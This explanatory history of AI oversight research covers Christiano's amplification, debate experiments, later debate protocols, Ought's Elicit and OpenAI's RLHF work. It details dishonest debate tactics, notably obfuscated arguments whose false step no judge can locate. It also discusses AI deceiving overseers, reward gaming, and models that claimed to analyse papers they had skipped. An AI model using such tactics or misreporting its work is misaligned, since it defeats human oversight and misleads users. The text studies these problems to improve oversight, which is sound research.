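log P(*z*) + Σ log P(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*),

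where both probabilities are the person's own judgments. The first term measures how plausible the notes seem, and the second how well someone who has read them can predict each outcome *yᵢ* from its circumstances *xᵢ*. For translation, the notes might be a dictionary and a grammar. For the cameras, they would be an account of the world that lets a person predict the video and also work out whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. The person can then apply the notes to new cases, so nobody has to trust reasoning that only the AI can follow.

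Christiano also objected to this repair in *My research methodology*. Suppose the best account of the world is in terms of atoms, and the video can be read directly from their positions. Notes that predict the video must then include all the facts about atoms. A further note, such as "this group of atoms is a person, and someone is deceiving her", makes the notes longer and so less probable, which lowers the first term. It doesn't raise the second, because it doesn't improve the prediction of any pixel. The search will therefore leave out the facts that the overseer wanted.

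Christiano noticed that this story was inconsistent, because a computer can't run an atom-by-atom simulation of a world that includes itself. But he thought a weaker version could really happen, in which the AI uses concepts that are simpler than ours but alien to us.

Christiano rejected any method for which he could tell a plausible story of catastrophic failure, even if the failure was unlikely. By that standard, one story was enough to count against amplification and another against the obvious versions of its repair, but neither is evidence that these methods would fail in practice. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) later used the problem of the cameras as the opening example of the Alignment Research Center's approach.

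### Arguments too long to check

At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people playing the AI systems. William Saunders, who had worked on the experiments at Ought, built the web interface. Debaters who knew a good deal of physics argued about the answers to physics problems, and online workers who knew little physics judged the debates. *Debate update* reports that many of the early judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who got all five questions right on a test of critical reasoning and at least one wrong on an easy physics quiz.

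Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The debaters tried to win by any means, and whenever a dishonest tactic succeeded, the researchers changed the rules.

| Dishonest tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Both sides list claims and objections, and the debate moves to one disputed claim at a time |
| Make true statements that mislead when taken together | Debaters can argue about which answer the statements really support |
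| Say something ambiguous and choose the meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment of the statement |
| Keep returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Claim 99.99% certainty when 98% is right, and win 98% of the time | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

Researchers could not save a copy of a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered those questions instead.

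One tactic still worked after every change: a dishonest debater could make an argument that had to contain a mistake, since its conclusion was false, but neither side could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks some statement *A* that is as likely to be true as not, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these two steps is false, but nobody can say which without knowing whether *A* is true. If the debater chooses further statements suitably, they can split each step again and still have only one false step. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has 1,024 steps.

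A dishonest argument might have 1,000 steps, one of them false, with neither debater able to locate the false one. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will almost certainly find it correct. Checking 100 steps gives a 10% chance of finding the mistake, and a 90% chance requires checking 900. An honest argument for a true claim might also have 1,000 steps, all of them correct, and a dishonest opponent can still say that there is surely a mistake somewhere. The two cases look almost the same to the judge. A judge who initially thinks the two cases equally likely, and then checks 100 random steps and finds them all correct, should be only about 53% confident that the argument is honest.

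Splitting the argument further makes the mistake harder to find. If each of 1,000 steps is divided into ten, a random check will find a single mistake one time in 10,000. Splitting helps when the steps are too hard for the judge to check, but these steps may already be easy, and the judge still doesn't know which one to check. Debate was supposed to solve that by letting the honest debater choose which part of the argument to examine. A debater who can always tell which half contains the mistake can find it among 1,024 steps in ten choices, but one who has to guess every time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

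The chance of catching a false argument depends on the number of mistakes in it as well as the number of steps. If a false conclusion required 200 of the 1,000 steps to be wrong, ten random checks would find at least one of them about 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is fairly short or still holds up after a few mistakes. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

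The physics debates were some evidence of this. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Honest arguments were long too. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the two sides' probabilities for its final steps differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident of a step to side with the honest debater, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know physics.

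But the evidence consists of worked examples. Barnes and Christiano reported no win rates, hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden mistakes, and didn't compare physics with other subjects. In 2025 Barnes wrote that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The experiments do show that people can make arguments with hidden mistakes about ordinary questions in ordinary language. Researchers already knew that debate could fail when the best moves were too hard to compute, but they hadn't known that a dishonest debater could cause this so often.

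The result also undercut Irving and colleagues' mathematical case for debate, which assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano wrote that when debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only what they could have written out in full. This is a serious restriction because an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version people can follow is very long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the long version can easily be infeasible for the AI to produce.

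Amplification has the same weakness. If one of the subquestions is too hard for the model, the tree may return a wrong answer, and the overseer can't always tell the faulty tree from a sound one without expanding all of it. Barnes and Christiano had no solution for either method. By the time of the interview with Filan, Barnes was no longer working on debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution by giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits it into parts. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each part is to be true, without having to find any mistake Alice made. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She splits that part, and the process repeats until a human judge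 can decide a part directly.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an error can make up for all her earlier losses.

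Suppose Alice splits her claim into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again, which makes a 1,000-step argument. One step is false, and neither side knows which. Bob would lose to this argument in ordinary debate, but here he can say that exactly one of the first ten parts is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true. Bob then gives each of its parts a 99% chance, and each part in the last round 99.9%. The step that reaches the judge is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by a thousandth and Alice gains almost nothing.

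Under the main theorem, if Alice can answer every part correctly and her way of splitting is stable, she earns at least a known minimum on average by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with comparable computing power can also hold her average earnings to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best on average by answering correctly, though a dishonest answer can still win on a particular question.

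Bob may need far more computation than "comparable" suggests, though, because the bound contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody can run because it needs the true answers, so a real training process would have to find him some other way.

Stability means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer must change with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. Suppose the question is whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. But if 1,000 steps must all be correct, a single error reverses the answer, and ρ is 1,000. The minimum reward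 for honesty shrinks as ρ grows, and further with every round.

An honest argument that needs all its 1,000 steps therefore also does badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject such arguments for safety, since their protocol can't tell the true ones from the false. Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments, because the original problem was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones. The protocol is useful to the extent that true claims have at least one stable argument, and nobody knows how often they do. The 2025 version of the paper also defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it.

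Those three and Jonah Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a part at random, with odds that depend on how much each part matters. If Alice says that two thirds of the studies support a drug when most of them don't, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a study she has lied about. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, he might have to check all 50 to find a lie, so he can instead object that her argument is too sensitive. Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee covers every question.

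Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. For an argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps, any checker that is right at least 90% of the time needs at least 800 human judgments. This proves part of the 2020 objection. The proof doesn't cover cases where Bob already understands the subject well enough to know which part is false, so a better method may still be possible.

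Both protocols also assume that the human judge is reliable and that the debaters have learned to play well. Lechner and colleagues studied how debaters learn, and found problems on which opposing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. They also proved that for any number *d* above 1, there are problems that a learner can master after *d* mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which each error by the judge can cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d*. If *d* is 20, a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds, far less often than Ought's judges were, could leave the learner wrong in something like 20% of them.

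## Why did Ought build Elicit and then spin it off?

Ought built Elicit because its founders had long wanted to make tools for reasoning and had struggled to find research tasks they could learn anything reliable from. They made Elicit a separate company in 2023 so it could raise money. Ought kept using factored cognition in Elicit, which answers questions about scientific papers, but gave the small pieces of work to language models instead of people. It stopped testing whether people can supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

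### From forecasts to literature reviews

Ought was trying out language models before it had a product. Ought's *Progress update October 2019* (2019) mentions an attempt to have the models split questions automatically, which reached 30% accuracy on a set of complex web questions. The experiments on factored evaluation ended a couple of months later. In October 2020 Ought introduced Elicit as a tool for judgmental forecasting, which relies on people's judgment because there is too little data for a statistical model.

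A forecaster could use Elicit to break a question into parts, attach notes and probabilities to ranges of outcomes, and see what else those probabilities implied. People still did nearly all of the thinking. Ought planned for language models to suggest relevant factors, and eventually whole ways of splitting a question, for the forecaster to accept or reject.

The older research plan was still part of this. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* argues that a model trained to imitate people probably won't get far beyond human ability, and that learning by trial and error needs quick feedback, which long-term forecasts don't provide. Ought therefore expected to need "yet unproven approaches such as factored cognition, factored evaluation, or debate". Ought also called forecasting a proving ground for safely delegating thinking to machines.

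That December Ought tested features built on GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released earlier in the year. Byun said in a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, that Ought decided to build a product at the start of 2021. Over the following year Elicit moved from forecasts to scientific literature. Ought had realized that many forecasts lacked good research and reasoning, which better forecasting software couldn't supply. It also wanted users who cared about how an answer was reached, as researchers do. By April 2022 Elicit could find papers, summarize them and combine the results. Ought counted about 1,500 monthly users by then and about 10,000 by August.

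### Why a product?

That August, in Ought's *AMA* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stuhlmüller gave his fullest explanation of why they were building a product and not just doing alignment research. His most informative reason was that a product would let Ought choose tasks that somebody needed done. In the early experiments, choosing tasks had been about as hard as choosing how to split them up. When an experiment failed, Ought couldn't easily tell whether the method didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings seemed brittle, and he doubted they would hold up in real use.

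The experiments support this. In about two years Ought went from exam questions to programming puzzles, music reviews and film reviews without settling whether factored cognition works. But a task that users need isn't always a good test of a method either. Stuhlmüller admitted that Ought sometimes learned nothing new about alignment from the most useful features, and that the best solution to a product problem might be a bigger model. He also worried that Ought might split up tasks that didn't need splitting.

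He also said that the team liked building things and that a product gave it faster feedback. Alignment research would have to work in practice at some point, so it seemed wise for some groups, though not all, to start there, especially if powerful AI was coming soon. Ought's approach depended on reasoning steps that people would endorse, so it needed users who cared about good reasoning. He doubted that Ought would have been building a product if it had been working on eliciting latent knowledge instead.

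In the 2024 interview, the founders also described a more personal motive. Byun said that they were both "product people at heart", and that she wanted to affect people's lives more directly than by publishing research that somebody else would have to put into a product. Stuhlmüller had considered a start-up at the end of his time at Stanford but thought it was too early, so he founded a non-profit to do research until the technology improved. On this account, Elicit was a plan that the founders had postponed. By the time of the interview they were running a company that sold Elicit, which may have made its development seem more planned in hindsight, but their reasons in 2022 had been similar.

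Stuhlmüller also said Ought could have run its experiments with models instead of people if good enough models had existed in 2017. But once Ought had better models, it did not return to the game with the honest expert and the liar. One explanation is in his 2022 answer, where he said models were barely good enough to stand in for online workers, which limited what Ought could learn from them.

### Supervising the process

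Ought set out the principle behind Elicit in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which describes a spectrum of machine learning systems. The spectrum runs from outcome-based systems, whose developers adjust all the parts together to improve the final result, to process-based systems, which consist of steps that people can understand and supervise directly.

Ought used the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no record of similar telescopes. Ought wanted people to be able to trust answers from scientific literature in the same way. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements might search for trials, check whether the participants were similar to them, discard trials with a high risk of bias and summarize the rest. To build a process-based system, developers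 have to break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own. Ought called this the fundamental problem and identified it with factored cognition.

Ought had two main arguments for working this way. First, developers would have to wait thirty years to train a system on the results of a thirty-year forecast, but they can judge the reasoning behind the forecast now. Second, a system trained only to get good results on some measure may learn to game the measure, a problem that amplification was also meant to solve.

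Ought acknowledged that its position was weak, because developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together, and after enough of this nobody can interpret the parts separately. Researchers in both image recognition and language processing had started with structured systems, then abandoned them because training everything together worked much better. Ought hoped to have a practical alternative ready in case early advanced systems caused trouble.

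James Brady, Ought's head of engineering, showed how this might work for the question "Was this a double-blind study?", in which neither the participants nor the researchers know who is getting the real treatment. The question could split roughly like this:

- Did the participants know which treatment they were getting?
  - Did the study use a placebo?
    - Which paragraphs mention placebos?
    - Does this particular paragraph say there was one?
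  - Could participants tell whether they were in the placebo group?
- Did the researchers know?

At the lowest level, a model reads one paragraph and returns a degree of confidence and the phrases that support its answer. Brady said questions like this take up much of researchers' time.

Elicit clearly resembled amplification in that it split questions and combined the answers, but it had no distillation loop, and its developers mostly chose the steps in advance.

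### Iterated decomposition

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought designed these steps. A developer began with a very simple program and ran it on papers for which Ought already had the correct answers. When the program got an answer wrong, the developer found the step responsible, improved it, for instance by splitting it further or rewriting the instructions, and tested the program again. A program could call a model thousands of times, so Ought built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a viewer that recorded every call.

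Reppert and colleagues started with the method Elicit already used, in which one model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and another answered the question from the top-ranked paragraph. They compared this method with their improved programs on questions they had set aside for testing.

| Task | Test answers | Elicit's existing method | Improved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
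| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| List the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| List the groups each trial compared | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

On the placebo task, almost all of the new program's improvement came from asking about every paragraph separately and combining the answers. The existing method had missed 14 placebos, each time because it failed to pick the paragraph with the clearest evidence. The new program also followed the researchers' own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, deciding whether any looked like a placebo group, and checking whether participants could tell which group they were in. This added little because whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might have known which group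 they were in, and so gave no clear answer.

An even simpler method, searching for words such as "placebo" and "open-label", was right 94% of the time, getting only two more trials wrong than the improved program. But it could describe the placebo in just two of 20 cases, compared with 13 for the program.

On the other tasks, the gains came from choosing better paragraphs and showing the model examples of good answers. Choosing better paragraphs raised accuracy on the question about keeping to the treatment from 53% to 61%, and examples raised it to 70%. More steps didn't always help. When Reppert and colleagues added a step that discarded unnecessary paragraphs before the model answered, the lists of experiments improved but the answers to the other two questions about trials got worse.

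These gains are useful for a research assistant but are weak evidence for factored cognition. Reppert and colleagues said the programs mostly helped by making better use of long texts. When they put the paper directly into the prompt, the model identified placebos 69% of the time and described them 30% of the time. Later models can take in far more text at once, so at least part of this advantage may have been temporary.

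Unlike the judges in Ought's earlier experiments, the developers also always had the correct answers, so they could check each answer and keep whatever changes raised the score. The steps were readable, but the developers chose them partly by their outcomes. Their work doesn't show how to supervise a system when nobody can recognize a good answer.

Reppert and colleagues saw the work as a step towards something more ambitious, and expected models to take over splitting up tasks and searching for errors. They suggested using distillation to run complicated programs with less compute. They also warned that without better tools, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise".

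### The spin-off

Ought was a non-profit in 2022 and was experimenting with donations from Elicit's users, and Byun said that it might later launch more commercial products. In September 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and most of its staff moved there. The company, also named Elicit, raised $9 million in a first round led by Fifty Years, a venture capital fund. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Elicit had more than 200,000 monthly users by then, about 20 times as many as a year earlier.

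An independent board decided to sell. Its members were the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, Christiano, and Owain Evans, who had written up the film-review experiment. None had a conflict of interest involving the new company, and they had an independent valuation and advice from non-profit lawyers. Ought received a stake in Elicit, but the board did not give the size of the stake or the sale price in its statement.

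Ought's board included Christiano, whose ideas Ought had been founded to test. The board argued that Elicit could do more for Ought's mission if it could raise money and grow. It also considered the sale financially prudent for Ought because of the value of the stake. The decision effectively closed Ought as a research group. Ought would do very little for the next few years, but might resume work if Elicit made profits for its investors.

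A year earlier, Stuhlmüller had called balancing research against users' needs a "fine line to tread" and thought a for-profit would find it harder to make good choices. The board did not discuss this risk in its statement. Elicit would now have to please customers and investors, who might not care whether the product taught anyone about alignment.

### Was Elicit still alignment research?

Well before the sale, some observers couldn't see what a tool for searching papers had to do with Christiano's ideas, which Ought had won early support to test. Stuhlmüller replied that Elicit continued Ought's experiments with human participants, but with language models doing the work instead of people. Ought wanted to find out whether systems made of understandable steps could perform as well as systems trained as a whole. He also thought that better reasoning tools would help people make decisions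 about AI.

One participant in the 2022 session worried that Ought was building the kind of AI people fear, one that can plan its way through vague, complicated problems. Ought answered that such systems were likely to arrive anyway, and that the danger lay in training a whole system on people's ratings. That kind of training can't distinguish a system with good intentions from one that behaves well only during training. The participant then asked whether the parts might also be misaligned, and might together pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Stuhlmüller answered that smaller models are less likely to scheme unnoticed, and that people can give better feedback on well-defined tasks. His argument about the parts is reasonable, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's older objection that well-meaning parts can add up to a harmful whole.

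Ivan Vendrov questioned whether process-based systems would be easier to understand once they became complicated. He thought he could often predict the behaviour of a system trained for a known outcome better than that of thousands of lines of human-written code. If so, people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome they want. The placebo program gives his point some support, since its designers didn't realise that half of it contributed almost nothing until they read the recorded steps, although having those steps to read is what allowed them to find out.

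Others asked whether Elicit might speed up dangerous AI research. Ought replied that if Elicit was useful enough to do that, it would be just as useful for safety research. But this doesn't show that the benefits would outweigh the harms. Ought said it would try to shift the balance toward safety by supporting safety researchers, and admitted that it was not yet doing this very well.

After the spin-off, the company emphasized setting an example more. Elicit wrote in October 2023 that it would show users they could demand transparency, show companies how to provide it, and so influence the labs that build the underlying models. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, which the company published in February 2024, contrasts safety measures that cost a developer money with ones that benefit it immediately. The post argues that finding more of the second kind would make it easier for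 companies to choose safer methods. Commercial success could then help alignment, but only if customers were paying for the process-based design, not just a convenient way to search papers.

### Elicit since the spin-off

Elicit reached $1 million in annualized revenue within four months of launching its paid product. In February 2025, when it had more than 400,000 monthly users, it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million and announced plans to expand beyond academic research. By mid-2026 its customers included seven of the 20 largest life sciences companies, which use it for work ranging from ranking possible drug targets to justifying a drug's price to regulators and insurers. In May 2026 Elicit reported that, in a test on 994 Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of medical evidence), its tool found 95% of the relevant papers and scored 96% on extracting data from them.

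In June 2026 the founders discussed how their views had changed on *Radically Better Reasoning*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Stuhlmüller joked that they had been "young and naive" when they committed to process supervision, but thought that the reasons for it had held up. He said that in an informal test that week, his team had asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug, and then asked how many they had analysed. He recalled that the replies typically apologised and admitted that the model hadn't analysed all 100. He thought this happens because developers train models to produce results that look right, and a user who read only the finished report wouldn't notice the missing work.

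Elicit's solution is a small programming language. An AI agent writes a program in it, which might have other agents screen every paper and then extract data from each one, and the software runs the program as written. Byun said this ensures that paper number 9,999 goes through the same process as paper number 5, though the agents can still misjudge either paper. The company spent much of 2025 rebuilding its product around this language to combine the flexibility of newer models with steps that users can check. As Ought's developers had predicted, the agent now does much of the planning that they did themselves in 2022.

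Elicit does some fine-tuning, mainly for efficiency, but it relies on models that other companies have trained on outcomes. It therefore applies process supervision when it uses the models, and has little control over their training. Ought had also hoped to change how models learn to reason. Stuhlmüller guessed that the large laboratories still do little to evaluate the process, though he stressed that this was speculation.

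Both founders have also become less attached to checking every step. Byun said one lesson from ICE was that reading a model's work in order is slow and doesn't scale. She suggested testing whether the conclusions are consistent and how much they change when the inputs do. Stuhlmüller considered it an open question whether better checks on outputs or on the process would solve the problem. He hoped models could attach evidence of sound reasoning to their answers, as a mathematician attaches a proof, but thought researchers had barely begun to develop this outside mathematics.

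Splitting up the work also leaves the problem of combining the answers. When a friend had cancer, Stuhlmüller used Elicit to search for treatments and still had about 5,000 papers after filtering. He doubted that a model could reason coherently about them all at once, even if they fit in its prompt. Elicit is now trying to have models build explicit records of what they learn, such as tables or diagrams of causes, and keep them consistent as they read more papers. Stuhlmüller said the company had not solved this. He thought it was fairly tractable to check particular properties of complex reasoning, but much harder to reduce something like a company's strategy entirely to steps anyone could verify.

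## How did human feedback become the centre of OpenAI's alignment work?

Judging by OpenAI's papers, human feedback became central because it worked with the language models of the time and kept producing clear improvements. In October 2018 OpenAI wrote that it had explored human feedback, debate and amplification only in a preliminary way and was "now working on scaling them up". By early 2022 it was using human feedback to train the models it offered to customers. Its main test of amplification on a real task, a 2021 experiment in summarizing novels, had mixed results. Christiano expected amplification to use human feedback, the older method, so the two were not simply rivals.

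### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is for tasks where people can recognize good work but can't easily demonstrate it or define it in a formula. Sixteen months before the amplification paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

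With a language model, the method has three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best one or ranks them.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model writes many more answers, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

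The scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference matters. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

A one-point lead for A means people should choose it about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reward model is only a rough copy of people's judgment, and it may give a high score to absurd text if it has never seen anything similar. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The full reward for giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is

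*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The objective is to make *R* as high as possible on average. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times more likely loses about 0.23 points. The ideal model under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a lead of 0.2 points, it ends up about seven times as likely as the other.

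Without the penalty, a model that Ziegler and colleagues trained to write positive text produced phrases like "instantly easily easily easily". In another run, a coding error reversed the reward but kept the text fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed reward trained the model to write only sexually explicit text while the researchers were asleep.

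### One part of a larger plan

Amplification requires a way for the model to learn from the amplified system, and RLHF can provide one if the amplified system judges which of two outputs is better. In the October 2018 experiments, the model instead copied the amplified system's answers, which Christiano and colleagues called a simplification. For many important applications, they expected to fit a reward model to the amplified system's judgments and then train the model to score well under it, which is RLHF with a better-informed judge.

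OpenAI could therefore work on human feedback without giving up amplification, and some of the same people worked on both. Christiano was the first author of both papers. According to Filan's introduction of him on a 2021 podcast, he later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. Amplification also needed a model that could understand a subquestion in ordinary language, but the model in the five toy tasks read statements of two to eight symbols, from a vocabulary of 10 to 30.

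### Human feedback on language

By 2019 OpenAI had GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent text. Ziegler and colleagues first trained it to continue passages from books in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style. After 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for happy text and 86% of the time for vivid description.

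Summaries were harder, and the main obstacle was the quality of the human judgments, even though this was a task that people could judge. Trained on 60,000 judgments, the models became what the researchers called "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing posts from the discussion site Reddit, and 98% of the time with news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones by a wide margin, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even more. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were just checking for copying, because that was a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. When asked to pick the best of four Reddit summaries, labellers and researchers agreed less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

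Ziegler and colleagues also said they worked on language first because amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all require people and models to communicate, and people express complicated ideas in natural language. They thought language models were "unlikely to be ready for these tasks in their full generality", and saw their work as a step in that direction. So in 2019 progress on amplification depended at least partly on better models.

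A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) improved the labelling by collecting judgments in large batches, giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. The team trained models similar to GPT-3 on about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. One of these models had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and labellers preferred its summaries to the ones people had written for their own posts 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

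Stiennon and colleagues also found that as they optimized a model more strongly for a high score, its summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Amplification alone would not remove this problem, because even with a better judge, the model would still be trained to satisfy an imperfect copy of the judge's preferences.

In their conclusion, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were "particularly interested" in tasks where people can't easily evaluate a model's output. They suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate quickly and accurately, and cited the amplification paper for this idea, which six of them then tried on books.

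### Summarizing whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a model to summarize books without asking labellers for whole-book summaries, because a labeller took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while the training books, mostly novels, averaged over 100,000 words. The researchers therefore divided the work into a tree of smaller tasks.

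| Level | What the model summarizes | Maximum length of summary | Summaries per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens | About 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | About 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | About 3 |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

A program split the text into passages, at chapter breaks or other gaps where possible. The same model wrote the summaries at every level. Its input also included as many preceding summaries from the same level as would fit, to provide some context on the story so far.

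To train the model on one of these tasks, Wu and colleagues first ran their best existing model on all the tasks below it in the tree. A labeller then either summarised the resulting text or compared two summaries of it that the model had written. The researchers trained the model to imitate the labellers' summaries, then trained it by RLHF on the comparisons. Each summary received its own reward, which didn't depend on the quality of the book's final summary. Labellers judged a summary only against the text it was based on, so above the bottom level they were checking it against other summaries rather than the book.

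Training began with passages from the openings of books, then added the first summary at level 1. The researchers moved on to the full tree only after these summaries looked good enough, because the higher-level tasks need sensible input. A single task took a labeller less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book. The project used about 100,000 human summaries and comparisons, and the same work would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

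People had to read the books to judge the final summaries. Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review site. These books were too recent for the model to have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Some of the labellers' summaries got the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's.

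Using new books was a sensible precaution. On an older set of questions about books and films, GPT-3 did about as well as the best existing systems without seeing any text or summary, apparently because it remembered the stories.

### Errors in combining the parts

Raters scored whole-book summaries lower than the summaries at any single level. A fact has to be kept in four rounds of summarizing to reach the top of a typical tree. If each round keeps an important fact 80% of the time, only 41% of such facts reach the top. Mistakes also carry over from one round to the next, and the model can't go back to the book to check them.

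Some mistakes began in the summaries of individual passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Other mistakes looked more like failures to connect the parts of a book. In a summary of Yaa Gyasi's novel *Transcendent Kingdom*, the main character's brother dies of an overdose under one name, then becomes a basketball player and dies of an overdose under another. A summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

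The summaries often read like lists of events. Wu and colleagues worried that splitting might fundamentally limit how well some books could be summarised. For example, love or resentment may build up through details that are each too small for a chapter summary but together form a main theme. Ought had run into the same problem with film reviews.

Training on the upper levels didn't help either. A model trained only on the first level-1 summary and the passages below it did about as well on whole books as one trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model with 175 billion parameters was noticeably worse than the one before it. One difficulty was that labellers agreed with each other less when working from incoherent text, so the training signal was weaker higher up. But Wu and colleagues had no good explanation for the decline and couldn't rule out a bug.

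### Did the results justify continuing?

Wu and colleagues described their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, but it lacked two important parts. A program split up each book, so the experiment didn't test whether people or models can find good ways to divide a problem. Wu and colleagues also didn't distill the process into a single model that could summarize a book in one step. Doing so would have required a model that could read much more text at once, and it would have saved little computation because most of the work was at the bottom of the tree.

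The results were still encouraging in some ways. People had trained a model to do a long task by judging only short ones, and the output was occasionally as good as a person's. A reader could also trace a doubtful statement down through the tree to the original passage. An obvious improvement was to let labellers and the model consult the book, with the lower summaries as an aid, which might have kept some errors from spreading. Wu and colleagues would have preferred this, but they started with the simpler version because the model could read so little at once and the alternative required more engineering and harder work from the labellers.

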